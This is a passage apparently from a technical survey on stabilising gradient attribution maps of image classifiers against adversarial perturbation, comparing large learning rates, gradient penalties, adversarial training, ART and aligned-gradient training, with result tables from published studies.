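A penalty on the input gradient, $\lambda\|\nabla_x \log P_y\|^2$, is simpler. Researchers first used such penalties to protect predictions. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020) explains why they help. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the outputs by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input, so an attacker achieves little if $J$ is small. Neither the penalty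 nor adversarial training directly stops the gradient from changing direction. If the gradient goes from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01), the penalty is tiny at both points, but the attribution map has changed completely.

Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the network's parameters instead of the image:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta)$$

Each update takes a step uphill in the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. According to *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), this method amounts to penalising the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters.

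### Why large steps end up in flat places

Suppose a network has one parameter $w$ and loss $\tfrac12 a w^2$, whose curvature is $a$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $w$ with $(1 - \eta a)w$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $a = 5$, each step halves $w$, so it quickly approaches the minimum at 0. If $a = 25$, each step multiplies $w$ by −1.5, so it moves further and further from the minimum. Gradient descent can converge only if $a < 2/\eta$.

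In a real network, the largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian, called the sharpness, corresponds to $a$. During training it tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then hover there, a regime called the edge of stability. In an example from *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) with $\eta = 0.01$, the sharpness levels off at 200. A larger learning rate lowers this level.

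*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) also concludes, from an analysis of gradient descent's discrete steps, that large learning rates lead toward flatter regions. Noise adds to the effect. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, the preference for flat minima has strength $\eta\sigma^2/|B|$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $|B|$ is the number of examples per step. Large learning rates don't have this effect for every loss function, and Wang and Xu (2023), in *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases*, tie it to how regular the function is.

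Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour use the term implicit curvature regularisation for training near the edge of stability to get steadier attribution maps. The method adds no term to the loss, and the developer only has to find a learning rate slightly below the one at which training diverges.

### From flat parameters to flat inputs

Attribution maps depend on the input, and a loss that is flat in the parameters need not be flat in the input. Proposition 1 of *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* connects the two kinds of flatness. Under this proposition, if the same network is trained with two learning rates, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian is, on average and up to approximation, no higher for the solution from the larger rate.

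1. Near convergence, the Hessian is close to a simpler matrix $G$, built only from first derivatives of the logits $z$. There is one such matrix for the parameters, $G_\theta$, and one for the input, $G_x$.
2. An earlier result on stochastic gradient descent limits the sum of the eigenvalues of $G_\theta$ to $2/\eta$.
3. By the chain rule, the derivatives with respect to the parameters and the input are related: $c\,\|\nabla_x z\|^2 \le \|\nabla_\theta z\|^2$, on average over the data.

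Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_{\max}(G_x)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{2}{\eta}, \qquad c = \sum_l \frac{\|h_{l-1}\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_x h_{l-1}\|^2}$$

where $\theta_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $h_{l-1}$ is the signal entering it. The proposition assumes that

- training has nearly converged, in a stable region and at a constant learning rate;
- the loss is twice differentiable in both the parameters and the input;
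- $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The proposition relies heavily on its third assumption, that $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises. For example, a network with two weights, $z = vux$, might have to output 4 when $x = 1$. With squared-error loss, $\tfrac12(z-4)^2$, the sharpness at a solution is $u^2 + v^2$. This is 8 for $u = v = 2$, and 64.25 for $u = 8$, $v = \tfrac12$. At $\eta = 0.01$ the ceiling on sharpness is 200, so both solutions are stable. At $\eta = 0.1$ it is 20, which rules out the second. But both networks compute $4x$, so their input gradients are identical and the larger learning rate does not improve the map. It only lowers $c$ from 4.02 to 0.5. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour found that $c$ rose with the learning rate, most clearly late in training. They didn't check this in the larger networks.

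Step 1 is also less secure for classifiers than for squared-error loss, which is the case the proof treats. It drops the second derivatives of the logits because their weight in the Hessian, about $1 - p$, is tiny when the network gives the predicted class a probability $p$ near 1. But with softmax the part that remains shrinks too. For two classes, its factor is $p(1-p)$. The extension to classifiers therefore rests on measurements showing that $G$ usually dominates the largest eigenvalues. Developers also commonly train transformers with adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each parameter and whose noise has a different structure, and the argument may not hold for these.

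The proposition is best read as a reason to try a large learning rate, and the experiments have to show whether it works.

### The comparison on Imagenette

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour attacked the gradient maps of 500 images per network. They rescaled each map to length 1 and measured sensitivity as the distance between the maps before and after the attack. If the map turns by an angle $\alpha$, this distance is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, so 0.61 corresponds to about 36 degrees and 0.10 to about 6. They stopped training at a set level of training loss to compare networks that had fitted the data about equally well.

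The last column comes from a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Lower sensitivity is better.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | CIFAR-10 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Smooth activations swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
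| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | 0.24 |

On Imagenette, the large learning rate matches the gradient penalty's stability and comes within a percentage point of its accuracy, while training with the penalty takes about four times as long. The most stable ResNet-50 is no more accurate than random guessing, so a robustness score means little without the model's accuracy.

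The ordinary network may be an unusually weak baseline. Its learning rate was 0.005, compared with 0.5 for the large-rate network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour used the lower rate because several of the other methods diverge at higher rates. Bhusal and colleagues start their CIFAR-10 network at 0.1. The right value depends on the network and the optimiser, but many developers probably already use a rate high enough to get part of the benefit, so they have less to gain than the fall from 0.61 to 0.10 suggests.

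The 0.21 is also a poor measure of what adversarial training can do, because the training was very mild. Perturbations for ResNet-50 were limited to 0.0001, while Bhusal and colleagues allowed 1/255 on the same dataset, about 40 times as much.

The result for sharpness-aware minimisation is harder to reconcile with the theory. This method optimises directly for flat parameters, yet training with it gave three times the sensitivity that a large learning rate did. Its settings may also have been too mild, or a large learning rate may help in some way other than by flattening the loss.

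The ranking changes on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training beats the large learning rate and the gradient penalty makes the maps less stable than ordinary training does. This can happen because the penalty doesn't control the gradient's direction. The large learning rate still helps with plain gradients, but it slightly raises the sensitivity of IG maps, from 0.11 to 0.14. Smooth activations do well in both ResNets.

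The attack used ten steps, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues used 300, so an attacker who used more steps could probably do more damage. The tests are also small by current standards. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour trained every network from scratch on datasets of ten classes, and leave full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work. On STL-10, a third dataset, which has few labelled images, a small transformer's sensitivity barely changed, falling from 0.69 to 0.65.

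Transformers need an adjustment because a single large learning rate makes their training diverge. The instability comes mainly from the final classification layer, where the curvature grows with the squared length of the incoming feature vectors, which are long in transformers. The ViT-B/16 in the table used a learning rate of 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for that layer.

A large learning rate can also make explanations less stable when a model is retrained, which tests with altered images can't detect. Meyer and colleagues retrained small networks on slightly changed tables of loan data and compared the explanations from the old and new models. Raising the learning rate made the explanations differ more, probably because large steps carry the two training runs further apart. With a large learning rate, a bank that retrains every month might give an applicant more consistent reasons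 within each month but less consistent ones from month to month. Smooth activations avoid this tradeoff. On life-expectancy data, replacing ReLU with softplus at $\beta = 5$ roughly halved the average change in the gradient after retraining, from 0.150 to 0.076.

### Why attention maps don't benefit

In a vision transformer, the attention weights are the shares of information that a patch takes from each of the others, and softmax makes them add up to one. An attention map displays these shares $a_i$, and its stability depends on their entropy $-\sum_i a_i\log a_i$, which is highest when all the shares are equal and zero when one share is one.

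Proposition 2 gives an upper limit on how far an attack can move a layer's map, and this limit is higher when the layer's entropy can go lower. With two patches and no minimum entropy, the shares can go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the entropy can't fall below 0.325, the most extreme shares are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are 1.13 apart. If only equal shares are possible, the map can't change. An attacker limited to small changes in the pixels may not reach the upper limit.

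Large learning rates enlarge the weight matrices that produce the attention scores, and larger scores make softmax favour a few patches more strongly. In ViT-B/16, the average attention entropy was about 5.3, almost the maximum, in every layer at a learning rate of 0.001, but between 4.0 and 4.9 at 0.45.

To test whether softmax is responsible, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour replaced it with kernelised attention. Kernelised attention applies GELU, a smooth activation function, to the two sets of vectors that softmax attention compares, then multiplies them without forcing the results to add up to one. The table gives the sensitivity of five kinds of attention map on Imagenette.

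| Attention map | Softmax, ordinary rate | Softmax, large rate | Kernelised, ordinary rate | Kernelised, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average of all layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

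The large learning rate makes four of the five maps less stable with softmax, but with kernelised attention it makes three more stable and one less stable. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't give users steadier maps, because four of the five are still more sensitive in the last column than in the first. Softmax attention in the first column is so close to uniform that an attack has little to change. Raising the softmax temperature would also increase stability merely by making attention more uniform.

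The improvement also depends on GELU. With ReLU, softplus and two other functions, maps further from uniform were again more sensitive. Developers who switch to kernelised attention also can't reuse pretrained weights. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour present the switch as a test of the mechanism, not a finished remedy.

The CIFAR-10 results don't fit the pattern. With ordinary softmax attention, the large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's map from 0.91 to 0.00 and that of the average map from 0.59 to 0.34, but entropy hardly changed. Something besides entropy must affect sensitivity, at least in small transformers.

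### Blurring the network's own features

Bhusal and colleagues combine adversarial training with a small change to the architecture. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, grids that record where it has detected some pattern. After the first block of layers, they blur each map $A$ with a Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}$ that covers 3 × 3 positions, mix the blurred maps with a learned layer, and add the result to the original:

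$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(\mathcal{G}(A))$$

The blur removes abrupt differences between neighbouring positions, which should make the input gradient vary more smoothly. The unblurred copy keeps the detail the network needs for its predictions.

On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable under random noise, and blurring stabilised them further, especially on Imagenette. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and takes the worst case over nearby inputs, so lower is better. For gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised it from 11.03 to 13.12, and blurring brought it down to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised it from 2.33 to 2.55, and blurring brought it down only to 2.54.

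Bhusal and colleagues see a trade-off in which adversarial training makes maps change even when the output hardly does. But the ratio of map change to output change can mislead, because it can rise even when both changes shrink. Suppose an attack changes an ordinary network's map by 0.2 and its logits by 0.1, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training cuts these changes to 0.1 and 0.04, the ratio rises to 2.5. Adversarial training is meant to keep the output stable, so some of the apparent harm probably comes from the smaller denominator.

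Blurring did not clearly make the maps less faithful. Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scored pixels, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and measured how much the output degraded. Adding blurring to adversarial training raised the score from 0.13 to 0.19 for gradient maps on Imagenette, but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.28 for IG on Fashion-MNIST.

Adversarial training sharply reduces accuracy, and adding blurring reduces it further. On Imagenette, accuracy was 96.3% with ordinary training, 70.8% with adversarial training, and 66.6% with adversarial training and blurring, while accuracy under attack rose only from 1.6% to 13.5%. Bhusal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks on fairly small datasets. The advantage of adversarial training fades on larger datasets, so adding blurring may help less there.

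## Training gradients to resemble the input image

Bansal and colleagues saw a goblet's outline in the gradient map of an adversarially trained network. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) also found, more generally, that the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace features a person would notice, although the networks aren't explicitly trained for this. Perhaps developers can therefore get stable maps by directly training gradients to resemble the input image.

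### Why robust networks have image-like gradients

Tsipras and colleagues argue that adversarial training removes a network's sensitivity to tiny changes that people also ignore, so it has to rely on features closer to the ones people use. In their toy problem, the label is 1 or −1, and one feature, $x_1$, matches it 95% of the time. The input also has, say, 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.04 times the label. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

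A classifier that uses this average has a gradient spread evenly over 10,000 features and zero on $x_1$. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.08 can reverse the signs of all 10,000 means, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to below 1%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, and its gradient is nonzero only on $x_1$. The diffuse map is still correct for the first classifier, because that classifier uses 10,000 weak features.

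Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that the resemblance also appears with randomised smoothing, not just adversarial training. Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by combining its answers on many noisy copies of the input. Much of the early evidence is visual, though. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* notes that claims of alignment between robust models and people rest mostly on pictures of what the models have learned.

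### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replace the visual impression with a number. Take a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $z^\top x$. Its gradient is $z$, and the distance from an image $x$ to the decision boundary is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|z^\top x|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

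where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. They call the middle expression the alignment. If $x = (3, 4)$ and $z = (1, 0)$, the distance is 3. If $z$ points the same way as $x$, it is 5, the length of the image itself, and no linear classifier of this kind can do better. Here, being robust and having an image-like gradient are the same thing.

A constant term $b$ already spoils the equality, because some of the distance may then come from $b$. The same happens in a ReLU network, where each logit splits into two parts:

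$$S_i(x) = x^\top\nabla_x S_i(x) + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial S_i}{\partial b_k}(x)$$

The first part depends on the alignment. The second comes from the network's biases and is constant within each linear region. Let $g$ be the gradient of the gap between the winning logit and its closest rival, and $\beta$ the difference between their bias parts. If we treat the network as linear around $x$, the distance to the boundary is at most

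$$\frac{|x^\top g|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

Replacing $g$ with the ordinary saliency map, the gradient of the winning logit alone, adds another error that grows with the angle between the two gradients. When the errors are small, the gradient at an image far from the decision boundary must align with that image. An aligned gradient doesn't guarantee that the image is far from the boundary, because the bias part can cancel the aligned part.

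Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks of varying robustness, trained with different strengths of gradient penalty. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary, but there was no visible correlation for individual images. The inner product of image and gradient was negative for about half the images, meaning that the gradient pointed closer to the image's negative than to the image itself. The alignment measure ignores this sign, and its median rose because the inner products spread further from zero in both directions.

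On MNIST, the two quantities were closely correlated image by image, but the median alignment stopped rising in the most robust networks. Etmann and colleagues attribute both results to non-linearity. In the ImageNet networks, the penalty made the logit gap more linear, and the share of the gap due to $x^\top g$ rose from about 40% to almost 100%. In the MNIST networks, that share started near 100% and fell below 50% at about the point where the alignment levelled off.

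### Nearby boundaries

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compares the gradient with the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Inside a linear region, the gradient is perpendicular to the plane where the boundary would lie if the region continued that far. But the region may end before it reaches that plane, and the real boundary may run in another direction, in which case the gradient map describes a boundary that the network doesn't have.

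Stable gradients reduce the difference between the gradient at an input $x$ and the normal to the decision boundary at the nearest boundary point $x'$. If the normal is the gradient at $x'$, and the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the two differ by at most $\lambda r$, where $r$ is the distance from $x$ to $x'$. Robust training increases $r$ by pushing the boundary away, so this bound tightens only if $\lambda$ falls by a larger factor than $r$ rises. The normal can be equated with the gradient of a score only if the classifier has a single score. With several logits, the normal to the boundary between two classes is the gradient of the difference between their logits.

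In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest point found on the decision boundary was 8.48. Adversarial training lowered it to as little as 0.41. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.9 to 1.23. These distances are between unscaled gradients, so part of the drop occurs because robust networks have shorter gradients, not because the gradients change direction.

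Wang and colleagues also apply the idea to networks that aren't robust, by starting IG from the nearest boundary point instead of a black image. This raised the share of the attribution inside the object's bounding box from 0.50 to 0.54 for an ordinary ResNet-50, and from 0.65 to 0.74 for a robust one.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for why the gradients of robustly trained networks resemble the input image. It starts from the idea that natural images occupy a manifold, a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. Lengthening a bird's beak keeps an image on the manifold, while adding static takes it off. Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the network must stay sensitive along the manifold to keep the classification loss low, so it mostly loses its sensitivity to static.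 The paper proves that, for very small noise, the share of the squared gradient pointing off the manifold equals the share of the output's response caused by off-manifold noise.

On this account, the gradient's resemblance to the image peaks at a moderate level of robustness and then declines. The theory also predicts that the best possible classifier has a nonzero gradient only on the parts of the image that distinguish the classes, such as the animal rather than the carpet when the classes are cats and dogs.

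### ART: a bound turned into a loss

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, turned the resemblance into a training method, ART. Let $g^y(x)$ be the gradient of the true class's logit. Adding and subtracting the images gives

$$g^y(x+\delta) - g^y(x) = \big[g^y(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\big] - \big[g^y(x) - x\big] + \delta$$

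and the triangle inequality then limits the change in the map:

$$\max_\delta \|g^y(x+\delta) - g^y(x)\| \;\le\; 2\max_\delta\|g^y(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the greatest length of $\delta$. If the gradient stays close to the image throughout the neighbourhood, it can't move far, because the image hardly moves.

The same argument works for any reference that changes slowly. If we replace the image with a fixed, unrelated picture, the $\epsilon$ even disappears from the bound. The bound therefore doesn't justify choosing the image over other references, and the support for that choice comes from the observation about robust networks.

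Gradients and images have different units, so Singh and colleagues use the cosine distance $d(g,x) = 1 - \cos(g,x)$. A similar bound holds for angles, but it is loose. A gradient whose cosine with the image is 0.9 lies 26 degrees from it, so two such gradients can be 52 degrees apart, plus the small angle between the two images. That is more than the roughly 36 degrees by which the gradient of an ordinary ResNet-50 turned when Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour attacked it on Imagenette.

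ART doesn't minimise this distance on its own. It uses a triplet loss, which compares the true class $y$ with the highest-scoring wrong class $r$:

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(g^y, x) - d(g^r, x)\big)\Big)$$

If both gradients are equally close to the image, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. It reaches its minimum, 0.13, when the true class's gradient points exactly along the image and the rival's points exactly the other way. Training repeats three steps:

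1. Starting from a random point in the box around the training image, take three PGD steps that raise $L_{\text{attr}}$. Call the result $\tilde x$.
2. Compute the gradients of the true class's logit and the rival's logit at $\tilde x$, with softplus ($\beta = 50$) in place of ReLU.
3. Update the weights to lower $\ell(\tilde x, y) + 0.5\,L_{\text{attr}}(\tilde x, y)$, where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, computed with ReLU.

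The network thus also practises classifying altered images, though not the ones that are hardest to classify.

Pixel values don't reliably indicate which parts of an image matter. In a photograph of a black dog on snow, the snow has the highest pixel values, so the loss encourages high attribution scores there. Singh and colleagues subtract the average pixel value on most of their datasets, which would give the dog large negative values, but this makes the target depend on the preprocessing. Etmann and colleagues warn that their alignment measure also changes with the colour space and the normalisation. Whatever the preprocessing, the target includes the background as well as the object.

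### Results, good and bad

Singh and colleagues attacked IG maps with Ghorbani's method and used PGD to measure attacked accuracy.

| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | Kendall | Accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 40.25% | 0.49 | 95.26% | 0% |
| | Adversarial | 69.00% | 0.72 | 87.32% | 44.07% |
| | ART | 92.90% | 0.92 | 89.84% | 37.58% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Ordinary | 60.43% | 0.57 | 95.66% | 0% |
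| | Adversarial | 39.67% | 0.56 | 92.84% | 50.12% |
| | ART | 61.37% | 0.73 | 95.47% | 43.56% |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 68.74% | 0.76 | 99.43% | 19.9% |
| | Adversarial | 86.13% | 0.88 | 98.36% | 87.49% |
| | ART | 91.96% | 0.89 | 98.47% | 84.66% |
| Flower | Ordinary | 38.22% | 0.56 | 93.91% | 0% |
| | Adversarial | 80.84% | 0.84 | 92.64% | 69.85% |
| | ART | 79.84% | 0.85 | 93.21% | 33.08% |

ART's best result by far is on CIFAR-10. The improvement also holds against targeted attacks like those of Dombrowski and colleagues, with a top-k intersection of 71% for ART compared with 32% for adversarial training. On SVHN, ART beats ordinary training by less than one point of top-k intersection, although Kendall's correlation improves more. On Flower, adversarial training slightly beats ART on top-k intersection and has more than twice ART's accuracy under attack. A developer who cares about both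 the attribution maps and the predictions would have little reason to choose ART for Flower.

Singh and colleagues combined the methods by choosing $\tilde x$ to raise the classification loss as well. This increased accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 52.31%, higher than with adversarial training alone, but reduced the top-k intersection from 92.90% to 74.24%.

They also used gradient maps to locate birds in photographs, drawing a box around the bright area and counting a success if it overlapped the true box well enough. With a ResNet-50, the success rate was 50% after ordinary training, 67% after adversarial training and 83% after ART. With class activation maps, which come from the last convolutional layer, the figures were 60%, 55% and 59%. For this network, the gain appeared only in the kind of map that the loss had trained. (With a VGG network, both kinds improved by about 4 points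 over ordinary training.)

### An image-like map with no information in it

As noted earlier, adding the same function to every logit changes the logit maps but not the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that these maps can take any form. To produce an image-like one, we can choose

$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + \tfrac{k}{2}\|x\|^2, \qquad \nabla\tilde S_c(x) = \nabla S_c(x) + kx$$

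for every class $c$. With $k = 1$, the shift adds the image itself to every gradient. As $k$ grows, the map for every class approaches a copy of the image, whatever the network has learned. Such a map is also very stable. If a typical pixel value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 8/255 turns the copy by at most about 4 degrees. IG doesn't escape either: with a black baseline, each pixel's score gains $\tfrac{k}{2}x_i^2$, so bright pixels look important.

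Suppose a network classifies two-pixel images into two classes, with logits $S_A = x_1$ and $S_B = -x_1$, so the second pixel has no effect on the output. The image is (0.2, 1) and the true class is A.

| $k$ | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | $d(g^A, x)$ | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 1 | (1.2, 1) | (−0.8, 1) | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 10 | (3, 10) | (1, 10) | 0.004 | 0.69 |

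At $k = 10$, the map scores the ignored pixel more than three times as high as the one that decides the class. A loss that uses only the distance to the image, as the original bound does, gives this map a nearly perfect score. The triplet loss instead rises towards $\log 2$, because the shift moves both classes' gradients towards the image. The loss can fall below $\log 2$ only if the two gradients differ, and a shift can't create a difference between them.

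The protection is only partial, because cosine similarity ignores the gradients' lengths. Let the image be (1, 0), the true class's gradient (1, 0) and the rival's (3, 3). The triplet loss is 0.56, which is below $\log 2$. But the gradient of the true class's logit minus the rival's is (−2, −3), so brightening the first pixel favours the rival, even though the true class's map shows that pixel as evidence for the true class.

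Singh and colleagues compared several losses on CIFAR-10, and the results show how little the triplet form contributed to the scores.

| Loss on the gradients | Top-k intersection | Kendall | Accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gradient | 74.78% | 0.71 | 91.34% | 15.15% |
| Euclidean distance to the image | 68.41% | 0.70 | 91.66% | 16.64% |
| Cosine distance to the image | 91.25% | 0.89 | 89.21% | 35.95% |
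| Triplet loss (ART) | 92.90% | 0.92 | 89.84% | 37.50% |

Training with the cosine distance alone comes within two points of ART on top-k intersection, but this is the loss that a shift can satisfy. Singh and colleagues measured stability on IG maps of the logits, which a shift also stabilises. Attacked accuracy was 35.95%, so the network must have learned more than a shift, which would have left it at zero, as in ordinary training. Some of that accuracy may come from training on altered images. These figures therefore don't show whether the maps are more stable because the decision is steadier or because a copy of the image was added to the logits.

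Maps of the log-probability would separate them. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_j P_j\,\nabla S_j$$

and adding $kx$ to every logit gradient adds $kx - \sum_j P_j\,kx = 0$, since the probabilities sum to one. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of $\log P_A$ is (0.80, 0) for every $k$, which correctly gives the second pixel nothing. The gradient of the gap between two logits cancels the shift too. Etmann and colleagues prefer it for a related reason: the scores themselves need not carry any information about the decision, whereas their differences do.

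Log-probabilities also have problems. Srinivas and Fleuret add a ripple to the loss, such as $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$, which changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the gradient by as much as 10. The gradient of the loss is also close to zero when the network is very confident, so small irregularities can dominate the map. Cancelling the shift removes one way of faking stability but does not reduce curvature.

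If logit gradients can take any form, it is odd that they have any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this hidden model more than the classifier's decision. To test this, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 that made the hidden model better or worse. They then generated images by following each network's gradients and measured how often an independent classifier assigned those images to the intended class. It did so for 59% of images from the ordinary network, 73% from the network with the improved hidden model and 16% from the one with the worsened hidden model. This last network had the noisiest gradients, yet it classified more accurately than the one with the improved hidden model (74.9% against 72.2%). The resemblance of gradients to images is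 therefore a poor guide to how well a network classifies.

### Do aligned gradients make predictions robust?

The shift shows that gradients can resemble the input even when the network's predictions are not robust. Adding $\tfrac{k}{2}\|x\|^2$ to every logit of an ordinary network that PGD always fools makes its gradients resemble the image, but every altered image that fooled the network before still fools it.

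Training for aligned gradients may still tend to produce robustness, especially if each class has its own target. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the classifier any altered images. Their loss is

$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla S_c(x),\, t_c(x)\big)\Big)$$

where the target $t_c(x)$ is a direction that should make the image look more like class $c$. The simplest choice is $t_c(x) = r_c - x$, which points from the image to a representative $r_c$ of the class, such as one arbitrary training image or the average of them all. A more elaborate choice uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Such a model estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable, both in general and as a member of class $c$. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the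 two is the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x)$, the quantity a classifier should have learned.

They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, limiting the change to the image either in total length (0.5) or per pixel (8/255). These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Accuracy | Attacked, total length | Attacked, each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
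| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to diffusion gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, total length | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, each pixel | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Alignment produced real robustness, which increased with $\lambda$. But it lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points, and adversarial training on each type of attack protected better against that type. On STL-10, where Ganz and colleagues had only 5,000 training images, alignment to diffusion gradients did better than adversarial training, with 74.79% accuracy and 43.53% under the per-pixel attack, compared with 54.90% and 28.30%. Alignment also did better on a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, except against the per-pixel attack. Adversarial training does poorly in both settings because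 it needs a lot of data and suits transformers less well.

The results for arbitrary images suggest that looking right to a person isn't essential. One randomly chosen horse is a poor guide to how a given photograph should change to show a horse, yet it gave most of the protection against attacks of limited length. The direction $r_c - x$ is the gradient of

$$-\tfrac12\|x - r_c\|^2 = -\tfrac12\|x\|^2 + r_c^\top x - \tfrac12\|r_c\|^2$$

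The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, just like the shift. The rest is linear in $x$, so the loss pulls the network towards a linear classifier that picks the closest representative. The gaps between such a classifier's logits are also linear, which leaves no curvature for an attacker to exploit. The network does not become fully linear, since a linear classifier of this kind could hardly recognise 80% of these photographs.

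The cancelling term also makes alignment easier to achieve than it looks. If $x$ and $r_c$ have equal length and are at right angles, $-x$ alone has a cosine of 0.71 with the target. Much of a high average cosine may therefore come from a part of the gradient that does not affect the decision.

Shorter gradients are another possible source of robustness. Etmann and colleagues propose an alignment penalty, $\|x\|^2\|\nabla S\|^2 - (x^\top\nabla S)^2$, and warn that it also falls when the gradient shrinks. Noack and colleagues use a loss that pulls the gradient towards a target map, taken from an adversarially trained network, and also penalises the gradient's length. To check whether shorter gradients explained the robustness, they repeated the training with the pixels of each target map randomly shuffled.

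| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Attacked, total length 80/255 | Attacked, each pixel 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.01% |
| Shuffled target maps | 85.70% | 58.20% | 1.87% |
| Intact target maps | 85.69% | 63.71% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training | 90.34% | 75.14% | 25.37% |

Meaningless targets gave nearly 90% of the gain against the weaker attack, so most of that gain came from shorter gradients. The shuffled maps hardly helped against the stronger attack, where the gain depended on the target's content. Adversarially trained models were still more robust against both attacks and more accurate on unaltered images.

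## Training a model to reproduce a robust model's attributions

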